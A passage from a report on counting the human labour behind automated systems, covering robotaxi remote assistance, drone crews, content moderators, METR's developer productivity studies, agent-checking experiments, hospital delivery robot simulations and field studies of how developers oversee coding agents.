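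Tesla also described its remote assistants as playing a "critical part in supporting vehicle safety", but said in the same letter that its software can drive safely without them. Every company said in some form that its software can do this, and each assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport incidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, which casts some doubt on that assurance.

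In Waymo's own example of a car overruling an assistant, the software delayed a suggested manoeuvre because it had seen a cyclist approaching. The car had better information than the human in that case. A car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has much less to check the answer against, and this may have been true in the school bus incident. If so, the hours spent answering such requests should be counted as safety work, whatever the assistant's job title. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated video, but it had evidence for neither.

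### Hours behind one desk

The companies disclosed more about shifts, which helps in estimating how many people each post requires. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, for an average of 42 hours a week. A post staffed around the clock, or 168 hours a week, therefore needs four specialists, plus cover for breaks, holidays and sick days.

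May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes therefore includes 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work, so covering a desk for one hour takes 1.12 hours of shift time. Tesla's staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Waymo described nine-hour shifts that overlap by an hour, such as 5 am to 2 pm and 1 pm to 10 pm.

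Waymo also retrains its assistants every six months, and they must pass a certification test for each type of request before handling it live. Motional's training takes about 60 days. A count of staff on duty is unlikely to include any of these paid training hours, which matter most for a growing service that is always hiring.

Zoox disclosed no staffing numbers but explained what happens when its remote assistants are overloaded. Supervisors track how busy the assistants are in real time, and the company can call in more people, move sessions to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Remote assistance can therefore limit the number of cars in service, much as monitoring time limited the number of agents in Herbold's simulated software teams. The fares lost by running fewer cars on a busy evening are also a labour cost, though the accounts would not record them as one.

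### Cruise, counted four ways

One company, General Motors' Cruise, did publish an intervention rate. It ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The following month the New York Times reported that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to five miles, which Michigan Public (2023) summarised as workers intervening "to control" the cars. DSHR's Blog (2023) quotes the newspaper's count of 1.5 workers for each of Cruise's 400 vehicles.

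In Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a Cruise spokesperson said that a remote assistance session typically took place every four to five miles, that cars were in a session for 2% to 4% of their time on the road, and that one assistant typically served 15 to 20 driverless cars. The assistants gave route information and did not control the cars. The cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it.

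Unlike Waymo's figures, those three allow an estimate of standby time. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift. With 20 cars at 4%, the figure is 80%. So Cruise's assistants spent somewhere between 20% and 70% of their time waiting. At 15 miles an hour, a car covers the four to five miles between sessions in 16 to 20 minutes, and 2% to 4% of that time gives an average session of roughly 20 to 50 seconds.

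Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, argued that the 2% to 4% was already low enough that reducing it further would save little money. For remote assistance alone he was probably right. At $30 an hour, one assistant for 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2 per car per hour, a small fraction of a driver's wage. The New York Times figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is so much larger because it covers a wider group of people, and the choice of group matters far more than any dispute over the exact rate:

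| Who is counted | Workers per car | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants on duty | 0.05 to 0.07 | One per 15 to 20 cars |
| Remote assistants employed | 0.2 to 0.3 | The same ratio, with 4.2 to 5 people per round-the-clock post |
| Operations staff | 1.5 | The New York Times count |
| All employees | About 10 | Almost 4,000 people and 400 cars |

The last row uses a company total from Fortune (2024). That total includes engineers developing future versions of the software, so it overstates the staff the existing service needed. The figure also depends on which vehicles are counted. Dividing by the nearly 1,000 vehicles Cruise recalled after the crash gives about four employees per car. Still, the rows come from one company in one year, and the highest figure is at least 150 times the lowest.

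The figure of 1.5 workers per car is also ambiguous because it may count people on the payroll or people at work on a given day. DSHR's Blog estimated staff and equipment costs at $306 a day, assuming 1.5 workers per car at Uber drivers' pay. If the newspaper counted people on the payroll who each work five days in seven, only about 1.07 workers per car would be at work on an average day, and the wage part of that estimate would fall by more than a quarter.

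Cruise had 15 to 20 cars per assistant in 2023. Waymo had 43 in 2026, or about 23 if only the cars estimated to be driving are counted. Waymo's 70 people on duty include its collision team, which Cruise may have counted elsewhere, so each Waymo remote assistant may serve more than 23 cars. The figures are compatible with a moderate fall in the need for help, but they are too loosely defined to show that it more than halved or to support an exact estimate. Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Waymo gave a number of people on duty, so there is no newer ratio to check Waymo's against.

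Cruise's internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the October crash but, Fortune reports, could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw. In 2026 the companies told the senator that they log remote sessions and review them after incidents.

### How many people fly a drone

Military drones have posed the same counting problem for longer. The US Air Force's Predator, now retired, had a two-person crew, a pilot and an operator who ran its cameras and other sensors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the Air Force regarded ten crews, or 20 people, as the right number for one round-the-clock patrol. At 4.2 people per round-the-clock post, filling the two seats would take only 8.4 people, and the remainder allows for training, leave and other duties.

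In 2011 the Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including crews, mechanics and the analysts who study the video. An accurate count could be two, 20 or 168, depending on what is counted.

A robotaxi needs far fewer people than a Predator because its software does the driving and nobody has to analyse its video for intelligence. The drone figures show how much a complete count can add. Counting crews instead of seats multiplied the number by ten, and counting everyone instead of only crews multiplied it by another eight.

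### Twenty-one disengagements or thirty a day

For years the nearest thing to a public intervention rate for self-driving cars was California's count of disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo reported 21 of them for 2020 over about 629,000 miles, or one every 30,000 miles. In a footnote to its letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared this with the account of a former "remote operator" who said he had to disengage the system about 30 times a day. Assuming he covered 100 miles a day, his rate was about 9,000 times the one Waymo reported. The office described the discrepancy as unexplained.

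Part of the explanation is that the man was doing a different job. *A secret weapon for self-driving car startups* (Jin, 2021), a Reuters article, describes an experienced safety operator who took part in road tests in San Francisco in 2021, as Waymo was increasing its testing in the city. He told Jin about cars that failed to stop fast enough for red lights or for vehicles that braked suddenly. His figure of 30 a day therefore measures the work of a test driver, not remote assistance.

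The 2020 report also covered a period that ended before the tests he described, because a reporting year ran from December to November under the California Code of Regulations.

Official sources differ on which disengagements companies had to report. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. That definition excludes cases where the driver took over only because the car was hesitating. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), however, describes the same rule as having covered any deactivation, even precautionary or routine ones. Companies seem to have preferred the narrower reading. Cruise advertised one "reportable" disengagement per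 28,520 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report, which adds that the companies compiled the numbers themselves.

However, a narrow definition does not explain the whole gap, because a takeover when the car brakes too late for a red light seems to count under any reading of it. Either San Francisco in 2021 was much harder for the software than the places and months that the 2020 figure covers, or Waymo judged that most such takeovers had not been necessary for safety. One anonymous recollection is not enough to show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to treat the figure of 21 as a measure of how much work the test drivers did.

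### What California will count instead

On 28 April 2026 California adopted new regulations, which the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents as the most comprehensive in the country. They abolish disengagement reports, which the department says gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed cautious habits with real failures. Companies must now report system failures in which a test driver had to take over, hard braking during tests, total miles, and "immobilizations".

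An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stuck and what staff tried before a person drove it. These reports will be the state's first regular public record of one kind of correction work. Until now, the department has learned of such cases from social media and the news.

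Under this definition, a car is not immobilized if a remote assistant's advice gets it moving again, so the company has nothing to report. California will record the cases in which remote assistance failed, while the far more numerous cases in which it worked will remain private. A company could double or halve its remote staff without changing its reports, as long as the cars kept moving.

The regulations introduce rules for remote assistants and add requirements for remote drivers. Companies must train and certify their remote assistants and tell the department who they are. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but the department has confirmed that a foreign one is acceptable, so Waymo can keep its centres in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Other remote drivers have no such limit, although taxi drivers do.

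The January 2026 text of California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) already has a broader category, "remote operations support", which covers remote assistance, remote driving, customer support and dispatching. A regulator that wanted a staffing figure could ask for the hours worked in each of these four functions. The Assembly's summary of the new reporting duties includes no requirement to report those hours.

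One requirement does force companies to pay for standby time. From 1 July 2026, a person who can see the vehicle's situation must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds whenever the cars are on the road. The need for this became clear on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

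That evening also shows a limit to economies of scale. A large fleet needs fewer standby staff per car as long as the cars need help at different times. A blackout, a flood or a faulty software update can stop hundreds of cars at once, and a larger fleet then means a longer queue for help. A company that staffs for the average day saves money on most days but has too few people during such an event.

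San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected that the state would rely on companies to certify in their permit applications that they meet the 30-second standard. It had asked for regular data on actual response times, but the department left this out of the rules. Without that data, the public will probably learn about understaffing from unanswered calls, as it did in December.

### Moderators by language

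Large social media platforms use software to find and remove posts, and employ moderators to review what it flags and correct its mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a report every six months that states how many people work on moderation, broken down by the EU's official languages, and describes their qualifications, training and support.

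In the same report, platforms must state what they use automated tools for, the tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and how many measures they took, broken down by method of detection. They must also state how many user complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Readers can therefore see the staff, the automated tools' output and some of the corrections in one place, which no robotaxi company offers.

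In its first report, in autumn 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German and 52 in French. A single total would have hidden how few worked in German and French. This matters for safety because moderators must be able to read a post to correct the software's judgement of it.

The law still requires platforms to report how many moderators they have, not the hours a labour account needs. A moderator who covers two languages may be counted under both, and one who spends half the week on European posts may count the same as one who spends all of it on them. X's figures therefore can't be used to calculate the minutes of human attention per decision. If a platform kept every moderator but halved their hours, its table of staff by language would not change.

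## Experiments and simulations that time human checking and help

Researchers can measure how long a person spends on one request or decision, which staff totals do not show. They can time people doing real work with an AI system, or simulate the work when a trial would be too disruptive. The results depend heavily on which parts of people's time the researchers count.

### Felt time and measured time

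The best-known of these experiments tested the AI tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects and earned $150 an hour for taking part.

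They listed tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A random draw then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most participants used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in working time:

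change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while machine learning researchers and economists predicted cuts of 38% and 39%, respectively. The measured time rose by 19%, after a correction because the tasks with AI were, by chance, slightly harder. The developers' oversight ratio P, human effort with the AI divided by effort without it, was therefore 1.19. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

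The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a two-hour task. The 9% probably understates correction work, because time spent finding bugs the AI had introduced could fall under a separate label for testing and debugging. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of the reviewing led to nothing they could use.

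METR (2025) considered its conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" sturdier than its conclusion that AI slows developers down, and the first also matters more for counting labour. The developers could still report how long they had worked. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on their own time reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. They did not know how long the tasks would have taken otherwise. An employer who wants a usable figure should therefore ask staff how many hours they worked rather than how many they saved.

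### The follow-up, and why it is weak

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 1.19 |
| 10 of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.82 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.96 |

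Both later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have saved no time. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because the experiment lost the people and tasks that had the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

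*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the experiment, starting from an overall speedup of 6%, and finds effects between 5% and 25% depending on the task and the developer. The average therefore hides considerable variation among the tasks that developers were willing to submit, and it leaves out the tasks they withheld.

Agents also made tasks hard to time, because developers often did unrelated work while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. An employer can record a remote assistant's standby time, but a developer fills the same kind of gap with other work, so the waiting isn't recorded.

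Researchers can also estimate time savings from coding agents' logs, which takes less effort than running an experiment. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and the analyst divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The result ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people, and METR treats it as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The person with the highest figure kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. An experiment that times one task after another would miss the gain from running several agents at once.

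This method measures human time only roughly. It counts every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and counts it once no matter how many agents were running. A one-line message is therefore recorded as ten minutes. The method could also miss much of the checking, since it leaves out time spent reading the agent's code without typing, and a reviewer may do that for long stretches.

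The time savings also include work that nobody would have done by hand. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work, because the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on.

### Checking an agent's finished work

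The developers in these experiments were experts checking code in projects they knew. Someone who asks an agent to find a price or fill a shopping basket often knows less about the subject and returns to the result after doing something else. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on that situation, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows the user a trace, a running record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

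In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace while running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting a list of tuna recipes and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

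The second study used finished tasks instead of live ones, and participants judged whether each answer was correct. They worked with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with clickable evidence, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for each of the others. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is loose, and the times include thinking aloud. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

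For the third study the researchers built the specification into the full trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, under a soft limit of five minutes each. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Old display | New interface |
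|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help participants catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They found errors about 40 seconds sooner, although with 12 people even that difference could be due to chance. They also became more confident, especially when they had just missed an error. A company that judged the interface by speed and user confidence would probably adopt it.

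Checking times such as these say little about cost until they are set against the number of errors people catch:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers caught)

With the new interface, a check took 3.7 minutes. Half the answers were wrong, and people caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%), so each error caught took about 14 minutes of human time. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people still caught 54% of the errors, each would take nearly 70 minutes. People therefore spend more time per error caught when the agent is more accurate.

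The timings leave out the work of writing the highlights and checklist entries, which the researchers did by hand without reporting how long it took. In a commercial product, a model would have to write them and would add mistakes of its own.

### Hospital robots that need staff

Help for a robot has to arrive at a particular place and time, so it is harder to fit into a working day than checking a document. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated two delivery robots and the staff they ask for help, using 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany, about 360 a day. The simulated staff are mainly transporters, who carry items around the hospital, with 30 on duty by day, 24 in the evening and 8 at night.

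A robot mission goes as follows:

1. A worker walks to the robot, spends about two minutes on coordination and loads the item, which takes 1 to 2.5 minutes.
2. The robot drives to its destination at three quarters of walking speed and shares the lifts with everyone else.
3. A worker walks to the destination and receives the item, which takes 0.8 to 1.5 minutes.
4. After a specimen or a set of instruments, staff spend two minutes on cleaning and the robot spends seven at a cleaning station.

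When a person makes the delivery, the same transporter loads the item, carries it and hands it over. The robot saves staff the carrying but adds a second walk, coordination and sometimes cleaning. For a blood sample, the extra handling takes about four minutes, so the robot saves staff time only on trips long enough to make up for that and the second walk.

For each new request, a simulated dispatcher decides whether a person or a robot should take it. It forecasts how the whole queue would develop under each option and picks the option with the lowest weighted lateness, which is the average minutes late across all requests, with each minute counted four times for specimens. The researchers compared a dispatcher whose forecast includes the staff time for loading, receiving and cleaning with one whose forecast assumes that this help takes no staff time and is available immediately. In both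 cases, the simulated robots still had to wait for help to arrive.

The comparison covered 18 combinations of staffing conditions. The fourth column of the table covers only the two arrangements in which transporters do some or all of the robot support. In the remaining arrangement, a worker stationed at each location does it.

| Dispatch rule | Robot missions a day | Staff minutes released a day | Missions started with no transporter idle | Weighted lateness per request |
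|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0.968 |
| Staff time included | 2.6 | 11.9 | 46% | 1.081 |
| Staff time ignored | 6.6 | 31.2 | 27% | 1.244 |
| Staff time ignored, missions capped | 2.6 | 14.3 | 59% | 1.170 |
| Random choice, about as many missions | 2.7 | 14.2 | 18% | 1.121 |
| Staff time included, idle workers required | 1.4 | 6.5 | 21% | 0.994 |

A dispatcher that ignores staff time makes deliveries later by 0.163 weighted minutes per request. Over 360 requests that adds up to 59 weighted minutes a day, equivalent to one specimen arriving 15 minutes later. Some of the difference arises because this dispatcher sends out more robots, and the average robot mission does worse than a human delivery. When the researchers capped it at the same number of missions as the dispatcher that counts staff time, it was still worse by 0.090 weighted minutes per request, so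 more than half of the benefit of counting staff time came from choosing better missions.

The capped dispatcher chose badly because its forecast left out staff time, which made robots seem fastest when every transporter was busy. If an urgent blood sample is waiting at such a moment, the dispatcher sends an idle robot, which stands at the door until one of the busy transporters can load it and then waits again at the other end. Where transporters did all the robot support, 95% of the capped dispatcher's missions carried specimens and 96% arrived late. It did worse than choosing missions at random.

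Including staff time avoids the worst of these choices but still leads to badly timed calls. The dispatcher optimizes only for lateness, and robots reduce predicted lateness mostly when the queue is long, so 46% of its missions started when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when the choice was random. Also requiring idle workers to be available for loading and receiving halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness to nearly the level of human transport, mostly because the robots were used less.

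The simulation also gives a reason to distrust "released" staff time, the figure a hospital would be most likely to quote. When transporters did all the support, the dispatcher that ignored staff time released 31 minutes a day. Yet deliveries and robot support displaced 11 more minutes of the transporters' other duties than when people carried everything, because the calls for support came when staff had other work to do. An account that adds up minutes without recording when they occur would report a saving that ward staff would not notice.

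Human transport had the lowest average lateness of any rule, but its lead came from the conditions in which staff were unavailable 80% of the time. When staff were unavailable 40% of the time or less, it did not differ detectably from the staff-aware dispatcher, which used robots for fewer than 1% of requests. A rule that sent robots out much more readily freed about 3.4 hours of staff time a day but nearly doubled the lateness.

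When the researchers cut the simulated hospital's roster from 62 transporters to 44, the robots' disadvantage grew, because they needed help from the same smaller group. Low demand for robots therefore does not seem to explain the disadvantage, although transporters spent only about a fifth of their time on deliveries. Adding a box at the destination where the robot could leave its load halved the gap to human transport.

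The numbers are less reliable than the mechanism because they come from one hospital and depend on service times, deadlines and staff availability that Siwek and Świetlicka assumed. The Freiburg records do not include the contents of each delivery, so the 40% share of urgent specimens is also an assumption. Halving that share reduced the overall benefit of including staff time from 0.165 to 0.096 on the same simulated days, while the advantage at an equal number of missions stayed at about 0.1. The simulated workers also answer every call, which a nurse in the middle of a procedure would not do.

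### How often to look

A person who supervises a long AI task has to decide when to interrupt it. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, turned this into a formula. An agent builds a document or program in a fixed number of stages, and a person can review it at only a few of them:

total loss = error left in the finished work + cost of all the reviews

The model has two main assumptions. Error grows with every stage since the last review, because the agent drifts from what the person wanted, and a review removes a fixed share of the error in the work done so far. Reviews take more effort as the work gets longer, because the reviewer rereads all of it. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should therefore never shrink as the work goes on. If reviewing takes a great deal of effort, all the reviews should come at the very start.

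To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a task has ten stages and allows three reviews. The first stage after a review has an error of 1, the second has an error of 2, and so on, and a review removes half of the error. The effort of reading one stage counts as either 0.5 or 2 in the same units. The last column gives the average quality, from 1 to 10, that Luo and Ding measured when they tried these schedules on ten web pages.

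| Reviews after stages | Error left | Stages read | Total loss, cheap reading | Total loss, expensive reading | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 6 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 6.2 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 7.7 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 40 | 7.0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 15 | 18 | 40.5 | 7.6 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 64 | 6.6 |

When reading takes little effort, the reviews should be spread out. When it takes a lot, the best schedule is earlier, with reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6, and three reviews near the end are worse than none. With those late reviews, the reviewer reads 24 stages' worth of material, four times as much as with the earliest schedule.

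The experiments give the theorem limited support. Language models played both the reviewer and the judge of quality. The experiments measured review effort with a proxy for how much work the reviewer had to look at, and did not time any people. On the web pages, the schedule at stages 2, 5 and 8 scored about as well as the one at 1, 3 and 6, and its gaps of two, three and three stages also fit the rule. Only the late schedule breaks the rule. In a second experiment, in which agents wrote sections of 40 research papers, the five schedules with reviews scored between 4.9 and 5.1, too close to rank.

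The assumption about rereading matters most in practice. If a tool shows the reviewer only what has changed since the previous review, the total amount of reading depends only on when the final review takes place. In this model, it is then best to space reviews evenly up to that point, and there is no longer a reason to crowd them towards the start.

### What a timed task leaves out

Studies that last a few hours or weeks cannot show what people learn over months. In the 2025 trial, developers did not get noticeably faster during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one person recorded as having more than 50 hours' experience worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial, and including that person's results reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. The ten developers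 who returned for the follow-up did better than the newcomers, but either practice or the selection of people and tasks could explain this. Participants in the agent-checking studies had one hour with the system they were judging.

New models also come out faster than new studies. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-4o for their second experiment and GPT-5 for the third, and newer models have since replaced both. Better models make fewer errors, but checking time won't necessarily fall in proportion, because a reviewer has to read even a correct answer before accepting it.

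Work outside the timed task is the largest omission. In the 2025 trial, the clock ran for the developer who wrote the code, including any changes made after a colleague had reviewed it, but not for the colleague. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

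Percentages alone are not enough to tell whether such teams saved time overall. Suppose a developer saves 10% of 20 weekly coding hours, while colleagues' review time grows by 50% from two hours. The team saves two hours of coding and spends one more on review, for a net saving of one hour. If review had started at six hours, it would have grown by three, and the team would have lost an hour overall.

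## Field studies of unrecorded work

Experiments can time only the tasks their designers choose in advance. Field researchers watch people at work or interview them about it, so they can find tasks that no time sheet or cost model lists. They have studied robot engineers, software developers, hospital nurses and drivers. They describe the work in detail but seldom say how many hours it takes.

### A year in a robotics laboratory

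For *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Yifan Miller spent a year with a team developing humanoid robots. One robot needed months of attempts to take the cap off a bottle, and the successful attempt became one second of a demonstration video. Engineers guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the room to suit it or did the task for it.

Miller also attended public demonstrations, including one where a speaker asked a humanoid robot for a hug and got one. An operator with a virtual reality headset and a remote control directed every movement from a spot the audience could not see. At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one robot round the obstacle course, but the camera operator filmed only the robot. Two of the engineers supported a frame that would hold the robot if it fell, and the other two steered it with a keyboard and a remote control.

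A prototype at a race gives little evidence of how many people a finished product will need. Repairs, which often took several people and lasted from several days to two weeks, are more relevant to later costs. A senior roboticist told Miller that one repair would take at least ten hours of continuous work, based on the team's experience of doing it many times. Even experienced engineers made mistakes halfway through and had to take the robot apart again.

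The laboratory presumably pays for all of this through engineers' salaries. Its payroll would not show how much of their time went on repairs, which a company would need to know to set a maintenance budget for the robots it sells.

### Why self-reported hours are too low

The engineers themselves did not think much of this labour. One told Miller that the team was "just tinkering" and that the work was "not that impressive at all". People record on time sheets what they regard as work, so someone who regards failed attempts as playing around may leave them out. Suppose a team spends 10 hours on a repair, 25 on failed attempts and 5 on the attempt that succeeds. If the engineers report only the repair and the successful attempt, the record shows 15 of the 40 hours.

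METR's programmers reported times that closely matched their screen recordings. Each report covered the total time for one named task with a beginning and an end. Self-reports become less reliable when people must first decide which activities belong in the total.

People also fail to report work they do during another task. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean minibus-style service whose software puts several passengers in one vehicle and changes the route as new requests arrive. One driver starts watching the passenger in the rear-view mirror as soon as a detour appears on the screen. Drivers apologised for delays they had not caused and explained route changes without knowing why the software had made them. Some took shortcuts or let people out near the official stop. One admitted speeding to make up lost time.

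In these cases, the software had picked a route that suited the passengers as a group, but one of them was unhappy with it. Because the software had not malfunctioned, an intervention rate that counts only corrected errors would miss all of this work. The company's logs might show that a driver left the route, but not why, and a driver who speeds has a good reason not to report it.

Most of the drivers' extra work adds no paid time, because they are already behind the wheel. Listing its hours separately would count the same minutes twice. The extra work has other effects, such as a more tiring job or a vehicle going too fast. Labour hours per ride can therefore be correct and still not show a change in how demanding or safe the work is.

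### Developers and their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into four forms of oversight. The last column of the table is an inference about what a record of the agent's run would capture.

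| Form of oversight | What developers described | What the agent's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Maintaining a file of standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete | The instructions, but not the time spent writing them |
| Planning with the agent | Drafting and revising a plan, splitting the task into small pieces, writing the crucial bit of code as a guide | The messages, but not the thinking between them |
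| Monitoring during the run | Glancing at the agent's reasoning, stopping a run that has gone on too long | The stops |
| Review afterwards | Reading the changes, running tests, asking for fixes | The requests for fixes |

Most of the participants hardly monitored their agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because participants split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. When a run went wrong, one developer found that redirecting the agent failed and that it was better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again. In mid-2025, some developers put the effort they saved on monitoring into instructions and plans. Herbold's simulation, by contrast, assumes a fixed monitoring time for each agent and does not count time spent writing standing instructions. Developers might monitor more if tasks were longer.

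Participants discussed review more than any other form of work. Some read every line of code going into an existing product, while one let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reading someone else's code is slower than reading one's own, and one participant spent quite a while working out how to change even a font size. Developers also felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have altered other parts of the program. If one reading takes 20 minutes and the agent needs two rounds of fixes, the review takes an hour. Luo and Ding's formula for scheduling reviews assumes that people reread all the work each time, and these interviews give that assumption some support.

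The developers also took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes or the agent's own summary of them.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers matched.

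Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could check in full. A labour count based on timing developers would therefore measure how much checking they can fit in, which may be well below the amount needed to catch the errors. The last shortcut is the most worrying, since people rely on the agent most where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

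Sixteen of the 17 participants used agents several times a week, and 12 worked for Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. Developers at other firms were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants had generous computing budgets, so they had little reason to limit an agent's attempts. A team that had to watch the cost of each run might plan more and retry less.

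Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, reports that besides reviewing AI output, engineers repair it, fit it into the existing system, rewrite prompts that gave vague results and choose among alternatives. In Garousi's own recent field study, engineers who requested a moderately complex feature received several versions of it, with optional settings and extra helper functions. They then had to work out which version suited their system's design, naming rules and speed requirements. Garousi suggests that companies could track rounds of prompting, review time per item and discarded suggestions.

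This magazine-style column draws on a quick search in summer 2025, not a survey of engineers. The search found one academic paper and seven blog posts, LinkedIn posts and similar pieces by practitioners. Seven of the eight sources discuss the burden of oversight, and only two discuss mental overload. Two have "hidden cost" in their titles, so their writers had already decided that the work was a hidden cost. The column is a useful checklist of tasks, but it gives no evidence of how common the tasks are or how long they take.

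### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

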